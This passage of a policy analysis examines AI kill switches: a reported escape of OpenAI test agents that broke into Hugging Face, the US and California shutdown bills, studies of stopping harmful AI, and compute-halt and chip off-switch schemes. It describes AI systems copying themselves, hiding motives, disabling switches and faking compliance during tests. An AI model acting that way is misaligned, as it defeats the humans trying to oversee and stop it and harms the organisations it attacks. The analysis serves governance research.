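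| Train a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Imported chips and scarce researchers |

The remaining dependence on chips matters because the United States controls chip exports too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70% of the national AI projects in the index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American technology. A country can therefore spend heavily on national AI and still be within reach of an American order.

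Chinese open-weight models offer a way around American control, but Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of future models, for example if attackers used a released model against Chinese targets. Copies that others already hold would keep working, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights they have lawfully obtained and keep enough hardware to run them.

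### Have buyers changed supplier since June?

The evidence of alarm is much better than the evidence of anyone moving to other models. France's president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But most of the large national programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski describe began before the June order, and the Sovereign AI Index came out two months before it, in April 2026. These programmes show that countries already wanted alternatives, but they can't show that the withdrawal increased that demand.

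In Britain, by contrast, most MPs voted on 16 June to reject a strategy for dealing with the loss of foreign models, even though one had just become unavailable. Party discipline probably decided the result, so it reflects the government's priorities at the time more than individual MPs' views. By late November the Prime Minister was discussing AI risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and offering to help them test their models.

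The business figures described earlier don't settle the question either. The American payment data do not cover foreign governments or many foreign companies, and OpenRouter's users may have chosen GLM-5.2 for its price. A clearer sign would be a large foreign buyer ending a contract with an American developer and citing the risk of a cut-off. Such decisions can take a year or more because of tenders, tests and existing contracts, so many might not be visible yet.

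If buyers do leave, frontier development could slow slightly, because American developers would lose revenue that pays for chips and research. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a growing amount of the developers' revenue comes from abroad, so they might eventually lose more than Anthropic did in June. Some of the money would still go to American chipmakers, and some might help Chinese developers catch up. The United States would also have fewer customers left to cut off, since another letter to Anthropic would not affect, for example, a hospital running K3 on a British computer.

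## Would a kill switch stop an AI system that is causing harm?

In an emergency, people may have to identify the AI system causing harm and its operator while the damage continues. In June 2026, by contrast, the American government already knew which models it wanted offline and which company ran them.

A kill switch is only one part of an emergency stop. Someone first has to notice the harm and find out which AI system is causing it. Someone with authority over that system then has to decide to stop it, and the order has to reach every running copy. Afterwards, people still have to deal with what the system has already done, such as stealing passwords or installing programs on other machines.

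Until the system stops, the delays add up:

time to stop = time to notice + time to identify + time to decide + time to switch off

A kill switch shortens only the last of these, though a law that settles who may use it can also speed up the decision. Anthropic began refusing requests to Fable 5 about 4 hours and 40 minutes after Lutnick's letter arrived. If tracing an attack to its source takes a week, replacing a switch that slow with an instant one would end the emergency less than 3% sooner.

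A kill switch also works only if somebody presses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also injure riders. These decisions are harder with an AI system in a data centre than with an escalator, where the danger is visible and the button is close by, because few people can see what the system is doing and fewer can stop it.

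### Who stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team, with help from its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Perez writes that OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own agents.

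Those four days seem to be counted from Hugging Face's public disclosure. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, about a week after the attack ended and nine days after it started.

Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off. Only OpenAI could do that, and for a week it did not know it needed to. If the agents had moved on to another company, that company would have had to defend itself as well.

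Hugging Face could block intruders and OpenAI could stop its own agents without anyone's permission, so legal authority was not the obstacle. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it halted far more than the test, in the first of the pauses described earlier. A law letting an official order a shutdown would have made no difference before 20 July, because the official would not have known which company to order.

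Reaching the agents was probably the easier part, because they ran on closed models and OpenAI did not have to find copies on strangers' computers. But switching them off could not undo the intrusion. The victim of a break-in like this still has to work out what the intruders saw or changed, and replace any passwords they might have taken.

The most useful improvement would have been a faster way to connect the attack with OpenAI. OpenAI might have made the connection sooner by monitoring its own tests more closely. Agents could also be made identifiable to the people they affect. In September, two members of Congress who cited the incident announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to track agents and verify who built them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).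 An agent that has escaped from a test might not identify itself honestly, so the identification would have to come from something the agent cannot change, such as the network it runs on.

Faster reporting to the government would have helped less. Californian law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what counts as one. The state's advisers want to cut the limit to 48 hours. But if the limit runs from when the developer learns of the incident, cutting it would not have shortened the week before OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day.

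California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants to hold the company legally responsible for what its agents did, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If he wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to watch their own tests, and that might do more to prevent another attack than a new power to order shutdowns.

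### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez collected some 1,400 incidents of AI harm to find out whether people usually stop harmful AI systems. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. He analyzed 1,213 of the incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of them, or about 970.

Perez analyses stopping along four dimensions:

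- Technical affordances are the parts of a system that someone can interrupt.
- Interruption authority determines who may stop what.
- Epistemic triggers are the kinds of evidence that justify stepping in.
- Epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts in the decision.

The last of these mattered in June, when no law established whether Amazon's, Anthropic's or the government's evidence should decide the dispute.

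The analysis also covers what was missing in cases where a stop was possible but nobody made one. For informational, economic and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional; for example, nobody had the power to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, the gap was mostly technical. The July attack fits this pattern if technical capacity includes the ability to tell what one's own agents are doing.

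A new legal power to order shutdowns would help less with runaway agents than with the other harms, where the usual obstacle is a lack of authority. A duty to build and maintain working controls should matter more for agents, which are the main reason some people want a kill-switch law.

A stop that works early enough prevents the harm and may never appear in a collection of harmful incidents, so the 80% figure does not mean that attempts to stop AI systems fail four times out of five. Other harms are over before anyone can react. If a chatbot gives someone false medical advice and the person acts on it at once, switching the chatbot off protects only later users.

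The coding also has limits, because although using two models guards against the quirks of one, both could misread an incomplete account in the same way. If a company quietly disabled a system and no report mentioned it, both would probably record that nobody stopped it. Coding whether a stop would have been possible also requires a judgement about something that did not happen. The study is good evidence that accounts of AI harm seldom mention a stop, but weaker evidence of how many more stops a better law would produce.

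Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it does not specify who may press the button or when. None of the 40 fully covers how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

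Older industries have had to work out how to shut systems down safely. A process plant has to shut down in a particular order, since closing one part too early can endanger another. On a railway, stopping one train affects others on the line. Stopping AI agents can involve both problems and a new one, because a sufficiently capable system may work against the people trying to stop it.

### What the American proposals would require

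Kill-switch legislation in the United States began with California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt through further training), according to The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. The bill would have required their developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined to include training as well as the models under the developer's control.

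OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face opposed the bill. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that critics called some of the bill's requirements technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, he argued that AI rules should be based on evidence and objected to applying strict standards to even a system's most basic functions, regardless of how risky its use was.

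Two years later, Newsom changed course. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state officials to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including ways to require an emergency shut-off. The order did not require any company to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Four outside experts advised on the work, among them Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

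Members of Congress had also proposed two federal laws. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. The table compares these proposals with SB 1047 and the recommendations that followed Newsom's order.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's 2026 recommendations |
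|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Companies selling advanced models in the United States | Large developers of advanced models |
| What they must be able to stop | Training, and models they control | Inference and access, for everyone or for particular users | The model | Training, agents and access |
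| Who decides | The developer | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | The developer | The developer, or the state if the developer cannot or will not act |
| Testing the switch | Developers' own testing protocols | No advance test, but an audit after an order | No details in Kennedy's reported remarks | Regular independent tests |
| Restarting | Left to the developer | No rule | No details in Kennedy's reported remarks | The state lifts its order once the imminent danger has passed |

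Kennedy's proposal is the simplest. He said that any advanced model on sale in the United States must have a kill switch, and that the company, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

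Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other three are an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend (loss of control). These three require no deaths or damage, so the government could act before a disaster, but it could not act on a prediction alone.

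This power might not have applied to OpenAI in July, because the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A court might accept that argument, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

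The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and many people took it as a response to the attack. If the sponsors did not revise the text before introducing it, they wrote the exclusion before they knew that a test could do this kind of damage. Congress could fix this by excluding only harm that stays inside the test.

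The bill is also aimed at finished systems. Its list of things a company must be able to stop does not include training runs. SB 1047 did include training, as do California's new recommendations. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, reports that California's plan calls for containment procedures that developers would prepare with their cloud providers. The providers' involvement matters because a developer cannot always switch off a model on someone else's cloud, as Amazon's Bedrock showed.

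Defying an emergency order under the House bill could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that earns $500 million a year from AI, the fines for 25 days of defiance could equal a year of that revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the same daily fine would be about 15% of its revenue. That company might find paying the fine cheaper than shutting down, at least until a court intervened. The bill lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the law.

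### Testing the switch and turning the system back on

A company may think it can shut a model down and then discover that a forgotten server is still running it. The House bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut models down, but the government would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. California's advisers want developers to show in advance that they can shut their models down. According to Al Bayan, independent bodies would repeat the tests regularly and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The amendment British MPs proposed in the spring also included regular exercises.

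The testers have to be independent enough to report a failure. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's advisers suggest licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

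The House bill has no rule for restarting a model. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of the order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with no answer counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the government would not have to list what the company must fix before switching the model back on. The June withdrawal ended after 18 days of negotiation without any such list, and the bill would allow that to happen again.

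California's plan is clearer. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency) describes a shutdown order that would take effect immediately and stay in force during judicial review unless a court suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

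Someone would still have to judge when the danger had passed. That is easy if the problem was one stolen account, but much harder if a model behaved in a way nobody can explain. An official might then keep the model offline for months because nobody could prove it was safe, or restore it because the attack had ended, even though nobody understood the cause.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the House bill, H.R. 9917, that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). WLRN listed it among the bills under consideration in mid-September, when the House had only a week left before its break for the midterm elections. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

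Kennedy tried to speed his bill through the Senate on 16 September by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican, objected. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate could still consider the bill in the ordinary way.

The news site Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a different bill, and that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would deal with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The senators had not published the draft, so it is unclear whether it would include a kill switch.

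California may move faster. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, and on 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). He was willing to call a special session if the legislature's leaders agreed. If they did not, he expected the next administration to complete the work five or six months later (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

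### Can a switch reach a system that is spread out?

Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, thinks a universal kill switch is nearly impossible today. He compares it to shutting down the internet globally (IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*). People use many models and agents on computers with different owners, and no single organisation controls them all.

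This is a good objection to a switch for all AI, which none of the American proposals would create. They apply to particular developers, and a developer of closed models knows most of the places where its models run. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models. According to Al Bayan, the Californian report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. A kill-switch law therefore works best on closed models, which are already the easiest to stop.

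Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone can halt it, together with emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure. Whether several switches help depends on how the system is arranged. Suppose each switch has an independent 90% chance of working. If any one of three switches can stop the whole system, the chance of stopping it is 99.9% (1 − 0.1³). If the system runs in three places and each switch stops only one of them, the chance of stopping everything is 73% (0.9³), and it falls further with each additional location.

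Organisations can also limit the damage without waiting for the developer. Security specialists who spoke to IT Brew recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs for its task. Its requests can then pass through a gateway that checks for warning signs such as a sudden jump in activity or an unusually large data transfer. If something looks wrong, the organisation can revoke that agent's access and leave the others running.

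One of the specialists, Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, suggests passwords and keys that expire. Unlike every kill switch described so far, these don't require anyone to notice the problem. If an agent's key lasts an hour and nobody renews it, the agent loses that access within the hour, even if people need a week to discover what it was doing. Expiry would not stop an agent that had stolen another key or could renew its own.

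### Could the AI system disable the switch?

Semafor points out that a capable model may anticipate a shutdown and try to prevent it. It could copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and testers have caught models trying all three.

Disabling the switch is the easiest of these to guard against. A model can ignore a switch that is only an instruction to shut down, but staff don't need its cooperation if they can cut the power or block the network using equipment it cannot reach. Keeping the switch outside the model's control is harder if the developer also uses its models to write and maintain the software that runs its data centres.

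Copies of the model are a bigger problem, although the evidence discussed earlier suggests that models could not easily make them in 2025. A kill switch is most useful before a copy escapes, so its value again depends on noticing the problem early.

Hiding is the hardest of the three to deal with, because people would have no reason to use the switch. A model that can recognise a test might also accept shutdown during tests and resist only in a real emergency. California's proposed tests could catch a weak shutdown procedure, but a model that passed would not necessarily be safe. Perez concludes from his review of the engineering research that there has been real progress on resistance to shutdown, but no robust solution.

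The House bill treats sabotage and concealment as incidents that justify an emergency order, but it does not make either one easier to discover.

### Could a government misuse the switch?

If the House bill became law now, the Trump administration would decide when to order a shutdown, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the catch. An administration could threaten a company it disliked or spare one it favoured. The two officials the Secretary would have to consult also serve the president, so they are a weak check.

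Defenders of the bill can point out that the government already got Fable 5 withdrawn in June with a letter that gave no reasons. Under the House bill, the Secretary would at least have to determine that a particular kind of incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response and explain the decision to Congress, and the company could go to court. But the bill would not limit the use of export controls, so the government could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

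Kennedy would avoid the problem by leaving the switch with the company. That would probably have been enough in July, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it had traced the attack to them. But in the June dispute, Anthropic did not believe there was an emergency. A company may not use a switch that only it controls if it wrongly thinks its model is safe or doesn't want to lose the revenue.

California's plan fits both cases best. The developer would act first, and the state could step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people were losing control, and a judge could suspend the state's order. These conditions would make political misuse harder but might slow officials down in a real emergency. To collect compelling evidence quickly, the state would need information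 that usually only the developer has, so the plan also calls for continuous independent assessment, with the full findings going to the state.

### What would a sudden shutdown break?

Businesses and public services that depend on a model would lose it without warning. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern about the House bill. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

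The House bill would not require most companies to build a kill switch, because it covers only those that earn at least $500 million a year from the most expensive AI systems. But if the prescription software relied on a model from one of those companies, it would stop working when the model was shut down. Paul's worry is therefore more convincing when applied to dependence on these models than to the cost of building switches.

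The damage need not be large if officials can choose something milder than a full shutdown. Suppose *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that acting now would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the possible harm is $500 million and shutting down the whole model for a day costs customers $50 million, the government should be at least 10% sure that the danger is real before ordering the shutdown. If it can remove the same danger by suspending one account at a cost of $10,000, a 1 in 50,000 chance is enough. Officials who can only order a full shutdown have to wait for much stronger evidence, and a real attack continues while they wait.

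Besides being a concession to business, the House bill's milder options could therefore let people act earlier, provided the milder step works. In July, suspending one customer's account would have achieved nothing, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

Having a substitute ready also lowers *C*, as Opus 4.8 did when Fable 5 disappeared. The bill asks the Department of Homeland Security to consider switching to an earlier version or a backup, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A substitute would help less if it were an earlier version with the same fault, or if the order covered every model the company offered. Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For a hospital, that could mean keeping enough trained staff to check prescriptions by hand, which costs money every year even without an emergency.

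Supporters of the House bill do not expect it to hold back the industry. One of them, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, calls it the "braking system that lets American AI accelerate". The supporter argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. This is a prediction from people promoting the bill, but if they are right, a kill switch could make AI systems easier to stop in an emergency and also speed up their spread.

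## What would it take to slow the frontier as a whole?

A kill switch at one company leaves every other developer free to carry on. As the earlier example of two developers showed, if only the leader halts, for *t* months, and it is *g* months ahead of the next, the best model in the world arrives late by at most

delay = the smaller of *t* and *g*

as long as the rivals keep up their usual pace.

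The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough value for *g*. It turns a model's results on many tests into one score, allowing for how hard each test is. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, so only the distance between two scores means anything. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 167 and Anthropic's newest model at 165. OpenAI's lead was therefore

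2 ÷ 14 = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks

On these figures, OpenAI could have halted for a year and delayed the frontier by only seven weeks.

### How far to trust the seven weeks

A lead of two points is smaller than the likely error in the scores. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If the two September scores were equally uncertain and their errors were independent, the true gap could be anything from a two-month lead for Anthropic to a five-and-a-half-month lead for OpenAI.

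Public scores also give little information about unreleased models. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, almost four weeks before it began releasing the model. Astra's lead inside the laboratory may therefore have been longer than seven weeks, unless Anthropic had an equally good model it hadn't released. Leads also change quickly. The page *GPT-6 Astra* on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, already lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

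The rivals might not keep their usual pace either. Let *r* be their pace during the halt as a share of their normal pace. Then the most the frontier can be delayed is

the smaller of *t* and *g* + (1 − *r*)*t*

Suppose OpenAI halts for 26 weeks. If its rivals slow to 80% of their normal pace without OpenAI's models and research to learn from, the delay rises from seven weeks to nearly 13. If they win its customers, hire its staff and speed up to 110%, the delay falls to about five weeks. Anthropic has strong models of its own, so it probably depends little on OpenAI's.

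Rivals may also halt at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their training in the summer of 2026. How much this slows the frontier then depends on how far ahead they are of the best developer still working.

### Who would have to stop

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had scored higher. Google's best score was 154.6, and Meta and xAI were slightly lower. OpenAI had passed K3's level on 5 March with the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind the frontier. Astra's score in September would put K3 about eight months behind, though a newer Chinese model may have narrowed that gap.

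The table applies these scores to a halt of one year, again assuming that everyone else keeps their pace.

| Who halts for a year | Who could catch up first | Most the frontier could be delayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Moonshot, in China | About 4 to 8 months |
| Every American developer | Moonshot, in China | About 4 to 8 months |
| Every American and Chinese developer | Mistral, in France | The full year |

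Adding Google, Meta and xAI to the halt makes no difference in this calculation because K3 had already overtaken them. But the differences between those scores are within the margin of error, so Google might have been next. Including China matters much more. Outside the US and China, Mistral's best score on Epoch's list was 142.5, about 21 months behind Astra.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a country gains little protection by switching off access to a model in an emergency, because American companies would still build superintelligence. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that he sees cooperation between the companies as one possible solution. He is right about Britain, which could halt none of the developers in the table. But an American order could reach both leaders at once and might delay the frontier by several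 months. For a delay of a year or more, the United States would need China to stop too.

### What a wider halt would have to control

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what governments would have to do to stop frontier development for longer. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities.

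His scheme starts with a limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. To enforce it, governments would gather every large group of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Equipment there would check for forbidden training runs and for tampering with the checks. Governments would also track new chips from the factory to ensure that they went only to monitored sites.

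These controls would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The scheme therefore restricts research on making AI more capable in general and on spreading one training run across many separate sites. Each country would enforce the rules at home and let others verify that it was doing so.

Customers could still use existing models and developers could still earn money from them, which would limit the disruption. This is almost the reverse of the June withdrawal, which interrupted a service and left Anthropic free to train.

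A government that wanted only to slow development would need much of the same enforcement system because, as Barnett points out, it could not enforce a slower pace without knowing what the chips were being used for. A government willing to accept less certainty could rely on less demanding measures, such as making developers legally liable for harm.

### Why preventing a model costs less than policing its use

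Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, whereas a few are enough to run it. Kimi K3, for example, runs on 16 H200s, so the chips for a 100,000-chip training run would make 6,250 groups of that size. To prevent the training, inspectors have to find one very large cluster or several closely connected ones, whereas stopping people from running the finished model means checking thousands of small ones.

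To stop people from running a dangerous model, governments would therefore have to extend the controls to small clusters. They would have to detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that chips ran only approved models. A hospital with its own copy of a harmless model would face the same inspections.

Deleting the dangerous model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Training produces copies on many chips and leaves checkpoints behind. Someone might also extract the weights from secure hardware by measuring its physical behaviour, such as its power use. The developer would be best placed to do this secretly.

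Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help build a dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm itself. A model that automated AI research could keep finding better training methods while running on unmonitored hardware, and rules aimed at human researchers would then do little to slow that work.

The argument depends on acting before such a model exists, and Barnett assumes that present models are not dangerous in this sense. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI has put Astra in its highest risk category for hacking. A model that is dangerous at hacking can't necessarily cause a catastrophe or automate research. But if a developer already has a model that can do either, the easier version of the scheme is no longer available.

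### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible. He judges that five of them would be almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in training methods, a new and much more efficient kind of AI, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive without people.

He cites estimates that improvements in training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of two to six. The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train, if the length of the training run stays the same.

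| Yearly reduction in computation | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 3,700 |
| 6-fold | 17,000 | 460 |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 1 |

If progress is at the slow end of the range, inspectors could still find the necessary hardware after three years. If it is at the fast end, they would have to watch individual chips. A halt would probably slow progress, because researchers need large experiments to test many of their ideas. But the range is so wide that nobody can say how long a limit on computation would remain effective without restrictions on research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

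Enforcing restrictions on AI research would mean keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government could not easily recruit many of them into a secret programme without others noticing. However, researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes.

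Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the size that triggers monitoring. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller sites, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites. Both measures would make the scheme more intrusive. A skilled developer might also disguise the traffic.

AI chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling. The total computing power of those sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If governments consistently lost track of 2% of new chips, the untracked computing power sold each quarter would be about six times as large after two years. That could eventually be enough for a large hidden training run, even with the other 98% in monitored buildings.

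The political obstacles are easier to reverse in principle. Companies may lobby against a halt, people who rely on AI may oppose one, and rival states may refuse inspections. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors could count missiles, which are much harder to copy than files. Barnett accepts that today's leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections, and that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases.

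Nobody knows exactly when any of these developments would make a halt impossible, so he wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring equipment and requiring developers to report what their models can do. He considers the present cost relatively small.

Some buyers would be hurt more than others. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them access through the cloud instead, which would expose them to the kind of cut-off that happened in June. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to protect themselves with their own chips and stored weights, but the more countries do this, the harder a global halt becomes.

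### Off-switches in the chips

Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves. In one design, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a digital file that an authority has signed and that expires after a set time or amount of computation. If the authority does not renew it, the chip stops or slows down. This control would work on smuggled chips, and with both open-weight and closed models.

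Barnett recommends a related control for the next generation of chips, which would have to prove their location in order to function. A trusted server could send the chip a question that only that chip's secret key can answer, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

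of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without moving the secret key. A chip that failed the test would shut down, so this is also an off-switch, though only for chips in the wrong place.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building off-switches into them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. Nvidia could also lose sales if its chips had off-switches. Days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected back doors in chips it sold there.

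The security objection is strongest against a remote switch, because anyone who stole the key could shut down chips around the world, including those in hospitals. A licence that expires needs no remote shutdown command, but if the authority's servers failed for long enough, every chip that depended on them would stop.

Controls in new chips would also take time to matter. If chip sales keep growing at the recent rate and every new chip has an off-switch from now on, older chips would still provide about 40% of all computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. The off-switches would make a large secret training run harder, but they would do little against someone running K3, which needs only 32 old H100s.

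An off-switch in American chips also would not work on Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A switch under American control would give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer domestic chips. A global halt would require China to put similar controls in the chips it makes.

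American legislators have concentrated on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, but not an off-switch. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by the end of that month, members of both parties wanted stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department had already acted on 16 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. That rule relies on the data centres to refuse customers and does not require any mechanism in the chips.

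### Would the developers slow down together?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for frontier development to slow down. According to The Indian Express (2026), he wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access to frontier models as employees. He also called for democracies to coordinate on safety standards, and for global cooperation that included China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his view.

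None of these measures limits training. Evaluators might make it easier for companies to agree on a limit, because each could learn from them whether its rivals were slowing down. At present, a company that pauses has to trust what its rivals say or guess from what they release.

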